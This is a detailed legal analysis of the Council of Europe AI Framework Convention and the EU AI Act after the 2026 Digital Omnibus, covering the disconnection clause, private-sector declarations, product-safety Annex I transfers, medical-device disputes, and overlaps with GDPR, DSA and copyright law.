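Article 22 makes the convention a minimum standard, because a party may always grant wider protection under the convention. But this permission doesn't override limits in other laws, so an EU member can't use it to add stricter rules where the AI Act forbids them.

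Article 27(1) lets parties that already have an agreement on the same matters keep applying it, as long as they do so in a way "not inconsistent with the object and purpose" of the AI convention. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, the AI convention would otherwise prevail over an earlier treaty between the same parties wherever the two conflicted. Article 27(1) mentions only agreements that the parties "have already concluded", so the default rules still govern later ones.

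Article 27(2), the disconnection clause, requires parties that are EU members to apply EU rules in their relations with each other. They must still respect the convention's object and purpose and apply it in full with other parties. The clause also covers parties outside the EU "to the extent that they are bound by such rules". That could include Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which take on much of the EU's single-market law through the European Economic Area.

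Article 27(2) is stricter than the 1989 television convention, which EU members applied among themselves only where no Community rule governed the subject. Even a Community rule that undercut the television convention would have taken precedence. Article 27(2) does not require EU members to stop applying the AI convention, and they lose the benefit of the clause if EU rules defeat the convention's purpose.

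In one respect, though, the wording is looser than in the 2005 trafficking convention, where an EU rule had to govern the particular subject and apply to the specific case. Article 27(2) refers more broadly to EU rules "governing the matters within the scope of this Convention". Suppose EU law regulated AI in detail but did not require companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. The convention's provision on such notices would still apply under the 2005 wording, but under the 2024 wording a government could argue that EU rules already govern AI and that the omission is deliberate. The condition about the convention's object and purpose is a weak answer to that argument, since the lack of one notice requirement would hardly defeat the purpose of the whole convention.

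No court enforces the conditions either. Article 29 leaves the parties to settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including through the Conference of the Parties, a committee of their representatives.

### Federal states and excluded subjects

Article 33 lets a federal state enter a reservation limiting its obligations to what its constitutional division of powers allows, provided that the convention applies to the central government. Where a provision falls to states or provinces that have no constitutional duty to legislate, the central government only has to inform them of it, give a favourable opinion and encourage them to act. The convention permits no other reservation.

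If the United States ratified on these terms, the convention would bind federal agencies, but the federal government would only recommend parts of it to states such as California or New York. How much this would exempt is arguable, because Congress could regulate most commercial AI itself.

Article 3 contains three exclusions, each worded differently. One puts national defence outside the convention altogether. Under another, a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect national security interests, with the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. A party may therefore still apply the convention to its security services, and it keeps its existing human rights duties.

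The convention also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not define "made available for use", so a frontier developer whose staff work with a new model every day, months before any customer sees it, could argue that the model is still in research. A government could reply that employees are users, or that such use amounts to testing that could cause harm. Article 25 still has parties exchange information, as appropriate, about serious risks that arise in excluded research.

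### What each party promises about companies

*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) uses the published drafts to trace how negotiators dropped the convention's direct regulation of companies. The drafts of June 2022 and February 2023 covered AI activities by both public and private bodies and gave individuals specific rights, such as human review of a decision. The July 2023 draft removed the direct regulation of companies and most of these rights, and the final text did not restore them. The governments' positions remain confidential, so it is difficult to document who wanted the change, though Stoyanova cites complaints that states such as the United States diluted the safeguards.

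Under the final Article 3(1), each party "shall apply this Convention" to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose. Each party must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to these actors or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration at any time.

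So far the choices differ. Overheid.nl records that Norway declared at signature that it would apply the principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine opted for other measures. Stoyanova finds it hard to draw a clear line between the two options, since even the obligations leave a party wide discretion. She also quotes the explanatory report as accepting voluntary measures in place of new legislation. A party that chose other measures could thus try to satisfy the convention with an industry code, provided the code addressed the risks.

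The EU's declaration is more specific. The EU will apply the principles and obligations to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU by implementing the AI Act. Other EU laws may contribute. This wording covers less than Article 3, which concerns activities throughout an AI system's life, including design and training. The declaration starts when a system reaches the market and refers only to the EU market, so it does not mention a company that builds a system in Germany and sells it only in Brazil.

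The EU can't use the declaration to drop those activities from the treaty, because Article 3 lets it choose only how to address them, and Article 34 rules out reservations of that kind. It would presumably have to point to some other measure for exported systems. The gap at the design stage is smaller in practice, because many of the AI Act's duties affect how companies build systems they plan to sell in the EU.

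### Why the EU joined alone

The Council of the European Union, where EU governments vote, approved the convention on 21 April 2026 (*Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080*, 2026). It is a different body from the Council of Europe. The European Parliament had consented in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

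In the decision, the Council claims exclusive competence for the EU. Only the EU may conclude a treaty that could affect its common rules or alter their scope. The Council reasons that the convention coincides "to a large extent" with the AI Act and related laws, so only the EU should become a party. This is a broad claim for a human rights treaty that also covers democratic institutions and digital skills, since digital skills are close to education, where the EU has only supporting powers. But the CJEU does not require complete overlap for exclusive competence, and a challenge would probably have been difficult.

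Article 3 of the decision provides that the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. This determines who implements the convention within the EU, but it cannot reduce the EU's obligations to other parties, because a party to a treaty may not cite its own law to excuse a breach.

The disconnection clause in Article 27(2) and its conditions apply to "Parties which are members of the European Union". Because the EU is joining without its member states, there will be no such parties for now. France and Germany, for example, will owe each other nothing under the convention as a matter of international law, so EU rules will govern their relations without the clause.

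A dispute over votes could change that. The Council of the EU wants the EU to have twenty-seven votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so any other party can block this. If the EU fails to get the votes, the Commission should propose letting the member states join the convention alongside the EU, and Article 27(2) would then apply to them.

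### Which rule prevails inside the EU?

Once the convention is in force, Article 216(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union will make it binding on the EU's institutions and on its member states. Like other agreements the EU has concluded, it will rank above the AI Act.

The convention ranks above the AI Act, and Article 27(2) does not qualify that rank while no member states are parties. If member states later join, this ranking need not contradict Article 27(2), because the convention itself would require them to apply the lower-ranking EU rules, as long as those rules respected its object and purpose. If an EU rule did not, the convention would take precedence over it.

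The AI Act and the convention do not conflict over national security. Suppose an EU country's intelligence agency buys a model only for surveillance. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security, and the convention does not require a party to cover such activities. The convention does include an understanding that security work will respect human rights, but it is addressed to a party, and the only party is the EU, which has no power over national security. The Council of the European Union also instructs the Commission to take no position on the subject in the Conference of the Parties. Neither instrument effectively supervises the agency. A person under surveillance would have to rely on national law or on the European Convention on Human Rights, which still binds the agency's government.

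If the same agency shares a general-purpose system with a public hospital, the AI Act's exclusion no longer applies, because the system is not used exclusively for security. The AI Act may then apply more broadly than the convention, which the convention's Article 22 allows.

A harder case would arise if the EU weakened the AI Act. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. If the EU abolished this right without replacing it, Article 14 of the convention would still require parties to have measures that give affected people enough information to contest a decision. EU courts would first try to interpret the remaining law, such as the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, consistently with the convention, which might fill much of the gap.

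If an amendment to EU legislation breached the convention, a claimant could ask the CJEU to annul it, because the convention ranks above EU legislation. The claim would probably fail. The Court tests EU legislation against a treaty only if the treaty's nature allows it and the relevant provision is unconditional and precise enough. In *Intertanko* (2008), it refused to test a directive on pollution from ships against the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because that convention did not, in general, give individuals rights of their own. The AI convention often qualifies its obligations with phrases such as "where appropriate", and Article 14 requires each party to provide remedies "consistent with its domestic legal system". If Norway, for example, had ratified the convention, the EU would still be in breach of its obligations to Norway, but Norway could raise the matter only through diplomacy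 or in the Conference of the Parties.

Even this limited protection has not started, because the convention is not yet in force. It therefore does not yet outrank anything, including the amendments the EU made to the AI Act in July 2026, two months after ratifying the convention. Until the convention enters into force, the EU's only duty under general treaty law is not to defeat its object and purpose. If it does enter into force, the EU will have to meet the convention's obligations with whatever version of the AI Act then applies.

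Parona (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI and the EU AI Act*, identifies another possible conflict. Article 16(4) of the convention requires each party to assess whether to ban AI uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In Parona's example, a national authority in an EU country relies on this article to ban a system that complies with the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI. Because the Act generally prevents member states from setting stricter rules, the manufacturer would object that the country may not impose the ban.

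Parona expected EU member states to ratify the convention themselves. Since the EU is joining alone, Article 16(4) is addressed to the EU, and a national authority has a much weaker basis for acting independently. The authority could use the AI Act's procedure against a compliant system that still endangers fundamental rights, but it would then be applying the Act rather than overriding it. Article 16(4) also requires the EU only to assess whether a ban is needed, so the EU can comply by considering a ban and deciding against it.

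### One model in four countries

Suppose a Californian company releases a general-purpose model, and banks in several countries use it to decide on loans and refuse applicants in Lyon, Oslo, Kyiv and Chicago. Assume also that the convention is in force and that Norway and Ukraine have ratified it with their current declarations.

The applicant in Lyon relies on EU law. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, she can ask the bank for an explanation and complain to the authority that enforces the Act. The developer has separate duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The convention binds France through the EU, but gives her little she could use in court.

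Norway has promised to apply the convention's obligations to companies, so Norwegian law must give the applicant in Oslo a way to complain and enough information to contest the refusal if the system significantly affects her human rights. If Norway adopts the AI Act through the European Economic Area, the developer's duties there will largely match those in France. If it writes its own statute, the developer may face different paperwork for the same model.

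Ukraine has promised only appropriate measures, so the applicant in Kyiv may find that the bank follows a voluntary code and that no authority will hear a complaint under it. She would be better protected if a ministry had used the model to refuse her a public benefit, because the convention would then apply in full, even if the ministry had delegated the decision to a private contractor. Even a party with this lighter commitment must therefore regulate AI companies when they do the government's work. This is probably the convention's most direct effect on developers that sell to public authorities.

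The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, so the applicant in Chicago has no rights under it. But US credit law already requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan, so she may well learn more than the applicant in Kyiv does. A developer therefore can't reliably tell what its customers must do in a country from whether that country has joined the convention. Nor could the developer escape EU duties by moving to Ukraine, because the AI Act applies to foreign companies that supply the EU market.

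### Does the convention add anything for private developers?

Parona argues that the convention and the AI Act complement each other. The convention adds a broader concern with human rights and democracy to the Act's detailed duties, authorities and fines. It also has no fixed list of high-risk systems, so it could prompt the EU to look again at systems that escape the Act's high-risk duties because they only prepare or assist a human decision. In Parona's view, friction between the two could lead to better rules when the EU reviews the Act.

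Rotenberg (2025), who took part in drafting the convention and runs a group that campaigns for AI policy based on human rights, is also hopeful. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* compares the two legal systems to a pair of stars that pull on each other. It also quotes the US State Department, which supported the convention in 2024 and called it a baseline for AI activities "by governments". If the US, a major signatory, understood the treaty that way, it did not expect much change for companies.

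The drafting history supports the same conclusion, since the negotiators removed the direct duties on companies and allowed parties a less demanding option. Stoyanova argues, however, that the convention's abstract wording need not weaken its obligations, because parties must read them together with human rights law.

For developers selling in the EU, the sceptical view is stronger at present. The EU promised to apply the convention to companies through a law it had already passed, so ratification gave those companies no new duties. Parona's hope depends on EU legislators treating the convention as a reason to strengthen the AI Act, and the convention gives no one the power to compel them. Outside the EU, the convention's effect on developers depends on the country. It could affect them in Norway if Norwegian law went beyond the AI Act to implement it, but it might not affect them in Ukraine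 at all.

Stoyanova describes a slower route that would not depend on any party's declaration. The European Court of Human Rights regularly consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and it could use the AI convention's principles too. Individuals can bring cases to the court, and governments must sometimes protect people from private companies. An applicant who got no explanation from a bank could argue that her government should have required one. If she won, the government would have to change its law, and the bank and perhaps the developer would then have to comply.

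## When does EU product-safety law replace the AI Act?

Annex I of the AI Act lists, in two sections, existing EU safety laws for products such as lifts, toys, cars and aircraft. A manufacturer whose product is covered by a Section A law must comply with both that law and the AI Act. If the product is covered by a Section B law, that law replaces nearly all of the Act.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It also added an equivalence clause for the products left in Section A and postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI.

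### The two lists

Both lists matter only for AI that Article 6(1) of the Act classifies as high-risk. To qualify, the AI must be a listed product or a safety component of one, and the safety law must require an independent body to assess the product. Since July, AI that serves only convenience, performance or similar purposes counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

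Software that looks for tumours in hospital scans falls under Section A because it is a medical device. Its manufacturer must follow both the device rules and the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

Cars belong to Section B. If AI operates a car's emergency brakes, Article 2(2) leaves in place only the Act's classification rule, a new article on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws. The provisions on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test programmes) apply only once the car rules have incorporated the Act's high-risk requirements.

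Article 2(2) displaces most of the AI Act where it applies, but it covers only high-risk AI. Oddly, a car manufacturer therefore owes almost nothing under the Act for AI in the brakes, but must still make sure drivers know that a voice assistant that just plays music is a machine. Read literally, the clause even displaces the Act's bans on certain practices, although safety components will rarely come close to those practices.

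The AI requirements for Section B products are supposed to be set through the product laws. The Digital Omnibus extended this method to seven more articles of the EU's civil aviation regulation. When the Commission adopts rules under those articles on AI safety components, the AI Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account". This instruction is weak because the Commission could consider a requirement, decide that it does not suit aircraft and leave it out. The Commission also has no deadline for writing any rules. According to the preamble, Section B laws are expected to incorporate the requirements "in due course". Until they do, an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy aviation law, which is demanding but may not cover, for example, the quality of training data.

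The high-risk duties do not yet apply to Section A products either. They were due to start in August 2027, but the European Union postponed them to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system on the market before the relevant date generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new units of the same type and model. Device makers therefore have a good reason to launch before August 2028.

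### How Section A limits duplicate work

The maker of the tumour software already keeps a risk file, a quality management system and technical documentation under device law. The AI Act lets it add the AI risks to that file (Article 9(10)), include the Act's quality procedures in its existing quality system (Article 17(3)), and integrate the Act's testing, reporting and documentation into its existing procedures and documents (Article 8(2)). *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amended Act with the changes marked.

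Article 43(3) takes the same approach to assessment. The company follows the procedure in device law, which then also covers the AI Act's requirements. Testing bodies approved under device law may assess the AI too if they have already shown the necessary competence. They must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

These provisions merge files and inspections but leave every duty in place. If the AI Act requires the company to examine its training data for bias and device law does not, the company must still do so. The provisions leave some doubt about how much a company may merge. The Commission must publish guidelines on them by 1 August 2027, but the guidelines will not bind courts. The Commission must also ask Europe's standards organisations for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws jointly.

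Certain product laws let a company assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards, the technical standards that the EU recognises as proof of compliance. The amended AI Act preserves that option only if the company also applies standards or Commission specifications covering all of the Act's high-risk requirements. If those standards or specifications are incomplete in 2028, the company will need an outside body to assess the product, which could be expensive.

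### The equivalence clause

Article 2(13) allows the EU to limit the duties themselves, not just merge the paperwork. It covers the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and the rules in Articles 17 to 25 on quality management, record-keeping, corrective action, and the duties of importers, distributors and others in the supply chain. It does not cover the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI, or the rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

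The clause applies only if a Section A law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act duty in question, and limiting that duty would not reduce the Act's overall level of protection.

Suppose device law requires clinical evidence that the tumour software works. The manufacturer could argue that this rule protects patients just as well as the AI Act's accuracy requirement does, and it may well be right. The argument is weaker for the Act's training-data requirement, which also guards against discrimination. Clinical evidence could show that the software performs well on average even though it misses more tumours in one ethnic group.

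The clause compares device law with the particular AI Act duty, so if that duty covers both health and discrimination, device law that matches it only on health does not fully match it. A manufacturer could argue that the word "or" in "health, safety or fundamental rights" makes a match on health enough, but the condition on overall protection makes that argument even harder to sustain.

The Commission judges equivalence in delegated acts, which it must adopt by 2 August 2027. Each act must specify the AI systems, the duties, the conditions and the extent of the limitation. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by three more. The EU courts could annul an act that did not meet the conditions.

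The clause probably has no effect until the Commission adopts those acts, though this is less clear. It provides that duties "may be limited, where and to the extent that" the conditions hold. "May" suggests a power that somebody has to use, and the preamble gives the Commission the task of identifying the cases. The acts would also have little purpose if companies could judge equivalence for themselves. But the clause does not name who limits the duties, so a manufacturer could claim that the limitation already exists and that the Commission will only spell it out.

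This matters little in practice before August 2028, because the duties do not apply until then. If the Commission adopts an act on the last permitted day and neither institution objects, the act should be in force by about February 2028, even with the longer objection period. If the Commission is more than a few months late, manufacturers will have to comply with both laws in full for a time. This would duplicate work for them but would not reduce protection for the public.

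Later changes that weaken device law could cause more trouble, because Article 2(13) does not automatically restore a limited duty. The Commission would presumably have to amend the act that limited it.

### The machinery transfer

A late delegated act on machinery would reduce protection. For example, while machinery was in Section A, the manufacturer of a warehouse robot that uses AI to detect people in its path could expect to owe the AI Act's high-risk duties directly. Now the Commission must write corresponding requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the safety requirements for designing and building machines.

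The delegated acts must ensure that the AI Act's technical requirements "are reflected", along with its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. They must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. This is much stricter than the aviation wording because it prescribes a result and a date. Some of the material will fit awkwardly in an annex on design and construction, such as incident reporting, which manufacturers do after selling a machine.

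A company that makes both the AI safety component and the complete machine should no longer need separate assessments under the two laws, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explanation from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks. The benefit may be modest, since Article 43(3) would already have included the AI requirements in the machinery assessment. Industry has nevertheless welcomed the change, according to a government paper published by the Northern Ireland Assembly.

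Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* calls the period until August 2028 a "two-year limbo", which is only partly fair. The high-risk duties for medical devices do not start before August 2028 either, so until then machinery is no worse off than medical devices. The Machinery Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027, as *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, an article by the testing company Intertek, points out.

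If the delegated acts are not ready by 2 August 2028, no EU safety law would require a robot's manufacturer to meet the AI Act's standards for training data, logs and human oversight until the Commission adopted the acts. Makers of AI medical devices would have to meet all of them. Article 2(2) already displaces the AI Act's duties for machinery, and no provision restores those duties if the replacement is late. General machinery law would still require the robot to be safe, and it has some rules of its own for safety components that learn.

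Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a machinery act, and either can extend that period by two more. To be sure of meeting the August date, the Commission therefore has to adopt the act by about the start of April 2028. If either institution objects, the act is blocked and the Commission has to start again.

Governments or the Parliament could sue the Commission for missing the deadline, but a judgment may not produce rules quickly. The Commission missed a December 2013 deadline for delegated acts setting criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the EU's General Court held that this failure was unlawful, but the Commission did not adopt the criteria until 2017.

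The Digital Omnibus contains an interim rule, but it doesn't fill this gap. Under a new Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation, a robot that complies with the AI Act's harmonised standards or common specifications is presumed to meet the machinery requirements "as regards high-risk AI systems". This lets a manufacturer use AI Act standards until machinery has its own. Before the delegated acts apply, however, the Regulation's Annex III contains no such AI requirements, so the presumption covers little. Standards are also voluntary, so a manufacturer could ignore them in September 2028 without breaking the law. Social Europe likewise objects that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. The rule also depends on AI Act standards being ready, and their delay was one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

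Some duties will disappear even if the Commission acts on time. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI in the workplace. The machinery acts do not have to reflect this requirement, so warehouse workers would depend on employment law for that information.

A robot system that also rated the performance of the people working beside it would raise another problem, because the AI Act separately classifies such monitoring as high-risk under Annex III. When a Section A product is high-risk on both grounds, Article 43(3) determines which assessment procedure to follow. Section B has no matching rule. The manufacturer could argue that Article 2(2) displaces the Act for the whole system, and a regulator could reply that it does so only for the safety function. The text does not settle the point, but the regulator's reading seems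 better because machinery law does not cover unfair ratings.

### The dispute over medical devices

The European Parliament's position, adopted on 26 March 2026, went well beyond machinery. It would have deleted Section A and moved that section's laws, including those on medical devices, to Section B, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026), a summary from a Portuguese technology institute.

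MedTech Europe, the device industry's European association, supported the plan. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* (2026) argued that Parliament had not deleted or weakened the high-risk requirements for devices, and that manufacturers would meet them through device law, in a single process. *Medical AI at Risk*, from Health Action International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, objected that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that give it meaning.

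Which of them is right depends on what replaces the AI Act. Health Action International is right about a transfer that sets no deadline for new duties, because Article 2(2) removes the existing ones at once. MedTech Europe's argument works only if device law must adopt the same requirements by a fixed date. The two sides also disagree about how much the laws duplicate each other. The preamble of the Digital Omnibus supports opponents of the transfer on this point, because it describes the AI Act as complementing product law on risks such as bias and unpredictable behaviour "without duplicating" it.

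The Council of the EU wanted the AI Act and device law to keep applying in parallel. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that disagreement over Annex I delayed a deal expected in late April. The negotiators were short of time because, without a deal, the first high-risk duties would have started on 2 August. In the May agreement, the Council's position on devices prevailed, as MedTech Europe acknowledged. Only machinery moved out of Section A, and the remaining products there got the equivalence clause. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

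The dispute has since moved to the reform of device law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the two regulations on medical devices and on diagnostic tests. According to Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, an evaluation had blamed the current framework for unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. The proposal would also make device law the primary framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). This change would give the industry much of what it failed to get in May.

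Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. Its text largely retains the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

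Testing organisations earn money from independent checks, but the two parts of the warning are connected. Article 6(1) classifies a device as high-risk only if device law requires an outside assessment. If the reform dropped that assessment for some AI devices, Article 6(1) would no longer cover them, even if devices stayed in Section A. Legislators can therefore narrow the AI Act by amending device law alone.

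The full Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the reform, and devices remain in Section A for now. If devices move to Section B before August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk duties will never have applied to them directly. Any delegated act on devices under Article 2(13) would also lose its purpose, because that clause compares the AI Act only with Section A laws. The Commission may therefore spend part of 2027 assessing whether existing device rules are equivalent to the AI Act's, although it has proposed to replace those device rules. The effect on patients depends mainly on whether the reform follows the machinery model, which sets a required result and a date, or the aviation model, which sets neither.

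### General-purpose models inside products

Articles 2(2) and 2(13) do not affect the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, because both clauses concern high-risk AI systems. The duties on models are in a separate chapter and bind the company that provides the model, so moving machinery to Section B did not change them. If a frontier developer licenses one model to both the robot manufacturer and the maker of the tumour software, it must give both customers technical documentation about the model. If the model is among the most capable, the developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

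The transfer did affect one duty that model developers owe to their customers. Under Article 25(4), the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply. The July 2026 regulation that made breaches of this duty subject to fines also removed machinery from the scope of Article 25, and Article 25 is not on the list of provisions that the machinery acts must reflect. The robot manufacturer can still demand the standard documentation under the chapter on models. If it needs to test the model more deeply, it must negotiate access, and a small manufacturer may have little leverage over a frontier developer. For the software maker, whose product is still in Section A, Article 25(4) will apply from August 2028 unless the Commission limits it under Article 2(13).

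If a frontier developer builds a medical device on its own model, the Commission's AI Office will supervise the model and national authorities will supervise the device. The AI Office has exclusive power over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but this power generally excludes products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

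## How does the AI Act fit with data protection, platform and copyright law?

Data protection, platform, consumer and copyright law apply alongside the AI Act. Unlike product-safety law, they can't replace parts of the Act. Savings clauses in Article 2 preserve most of them, so a company that sells a model in the EU usually has to comply with all of them.

### The savings clauses in Article 2

Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, EU rules on personal data, privacy and the confidentiality of communications apply whenever a company processes personal data in connection with the Act. The Act also "shall not affect" the GDPR and three related laws, except through Articles 4a and 59. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the reference to Article 4a replaced one to Article 10(5) in July. Article 10(5) was a narrower permission to check high-risk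 systems for bias. Article 59 lets companies in a regulatory sandbox reuse personal data for certain projects in the public interest.

Outside these two exceptions, compliance with the AI Act does not make data processing lawful. A company whose hiring software meets every requirement in the Act can still face a GDPR fine if it had no legal basis for using the applicants' data.

Article 2(5) of the AI Act preserves the liability rules in the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA exempts a hosting service, which stores content for its users, from liability for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it removes the content promptly after learning of it. This can protect a social network whose users post AI-generated images. The AI Act leaves the DSA to determine whether the company behind a chatbot is also protected. The company may not be, because the immunity covers information that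 users supply and a chatbot composes its own answers.

Recital 118 in the AI Act's preamble covers very large online platforms and search engines that have a general-purpose model built in. It presumes that their risk management under the DSA also fulfils the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This equivalence clause could spare a company the two parallel assessments that Graux and colleagues describe. But Article 55, which contains the duty to assess systemic risk, has no such presumption, and EU courts do not let a recital override an article. A company that skipped the second assessment would therefore risk breaching the Act.

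Article 2(9) of the AI Act leaves EU rules on consumer protection and product safety unaffected. The laws it preserves include the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by an AI product can claim compensation under the directive even if the manufacturer met every duty in the AI Act. If the manufacturer breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court must presume that the product was defective, so a breach of the AI Act could help the claimant win.

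Companies may try to use the CJEU's *Lidl* judgment against consumer authorities. In principle, the judgment protects a practice that meets every fairness requirement of the more specific law. Suppose a chatbot tells customers that it is an AI system, as Article 50 of the AI Act requires, and then pressures them into an expensive subscription. Complying with Article 50 should not protect the company here, because that article regulates only the disclosure and Article 2(9) preserves consumer law. The company would have a better case if the notice satisfied Article 50 but the authority objected to the notice itself, for example because it was too discreet.

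### Copyright

Article 2 of the AI Act has no savings clause for copyright. Instead, the Act builds on copyright law through Article 53, which requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the content they used for training.

A 2019 EU copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. The AI Act requires a provider to have a policy for complying with copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting these reservations. If the provider ignores them, the Commission can fine it and a publisher can sue it.

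The Act does not decide whether a particular act of training infringed copyright, and it gives developers no defence if they are sued for infringement. According to its preamble, the AI Office checks that a developer has a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, but does not examine the data work by work. A songwriter who believes that a model was trained on her lyrics has to go to court. The German collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI, and in November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright in lyrics that its models had memorised and could reproduce.

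The AI Act may have a wider territorial reach than copyright law. Copyright normally covers only copying within a country's territory, so EU law would not usually apply to copies that a developer makes in California. Under the Act's preamble, however, every provider selling in the EU should follow the copyright policy wherever it trained the model. It is doubtful that a recital can extend the duty that far, for the same reason as with recital 118.

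Copyright and data protection law also overlap on training data. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The draft covers private companies that collect web pages to train models. Such companies often rely on "legitimate interest" as their legal basis under the GDPR. To do so, their interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

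The draft suggests that companies leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping. One opt-out signal on an online forum may therefore count under both copyright and data protection law. It ends the permission to copy under copyright law, and respecting it is one way to collect less data for data protection purposes. Without a signal, copyright law permits the copying, but the forum users' privacy interests may still outweigh the developer's interests.

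### Checking a model for bias

Savings clauses work badly when one law requires something that needs data the other law restricts.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and it wants to know whether the software ranks Roma applicants below others with the same qualifications. It can't measure this without knowing which applicants are Roma. Ethnic origin is a special category of data under the GDPR, and Article 9 forbids processing it unless an exception applies. From December 2027, Article 10 of the AI Act will require the company to look for this kind of bias and correct it.

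With only a savings clause, both rules would apply in full. The company could ask applicants for explicit consent, but many would refuse and those who agreed might not be typical. It could guess ethnic origin from names, which is inaccurate and probably still counts as processing sensitive data. The two laws would not strictly conflict, because the company could obey both by getting consent. But it would have to check for bias with poor data, and the clause would not permit it to use better data.

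Article 4a of the AI Act permits the processing of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, and it relies on Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR to do so. That provision allows the processing of sensitive data for a substantial public interest if EU or national law provides a basis and suitable safeguards. The preamble of the Digital Omnibus on AI declares detecting and correcting bias to be such an interest and presents Article 4a as the legal basis. So Article 4a does not really override the GDPR, although the exception in Article 2(7) makes it look that way.

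Processing sensitive data to correct bias must be strictly necessary, and six further conditions apply. The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must set technical limits on reusing the data and protect it with measures such as pseudonymisation. It must also control and document access, and keep the data from other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Finally, it must record why it needed sensitive data.

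The old Article 10(5) covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers organisations that use such systems, and providers and users of all other AI systems and models. A frontier developer can therefore test a general-purpose model for ethnic bias before anyone builds a hiring tool on it. For those newly covered, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a does not require them to test.

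The conditions in Article 4a apply "in addition to" the GDPR, so the company still needs an ordinary legal basis for processing personal data. The provider of a high-risk system can cite its legal duty to correct bias as that basis. But Article 4a imposes no such duty on the developer of a general-purpose model, who will probably have to rely on legitimate interest.

The ban on access by other parties could also cause trouble when an employer discovers bias in its own applicants' records but only the developer can retrain the model. The employer could send the developer its results but apparently not the records. It is unclear whether an outside auditor counts as another party.

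In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported simpler AI rules but warned that simplification must not weaken the protection of fundamental rights (IDPC, *EDPB and EDPS support streamlining AI Act implementation*, 2026). The final text partly addresses that concern by holding every company that uses Article 4a to a strict necessity standard. Stephan Geering, who works on AI compliance at the education software company Blackboard, still thought in June that "the balance isn't quite right yet" (quoted in Roccia, *A view from Brussels*).

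### The Data Act's conflict rule

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. Article 1(5) contains a savings clause for data protection law. Unlike the AI Act, it also provides that data protection law "shall prevail" if it conflicts with the Data Act.

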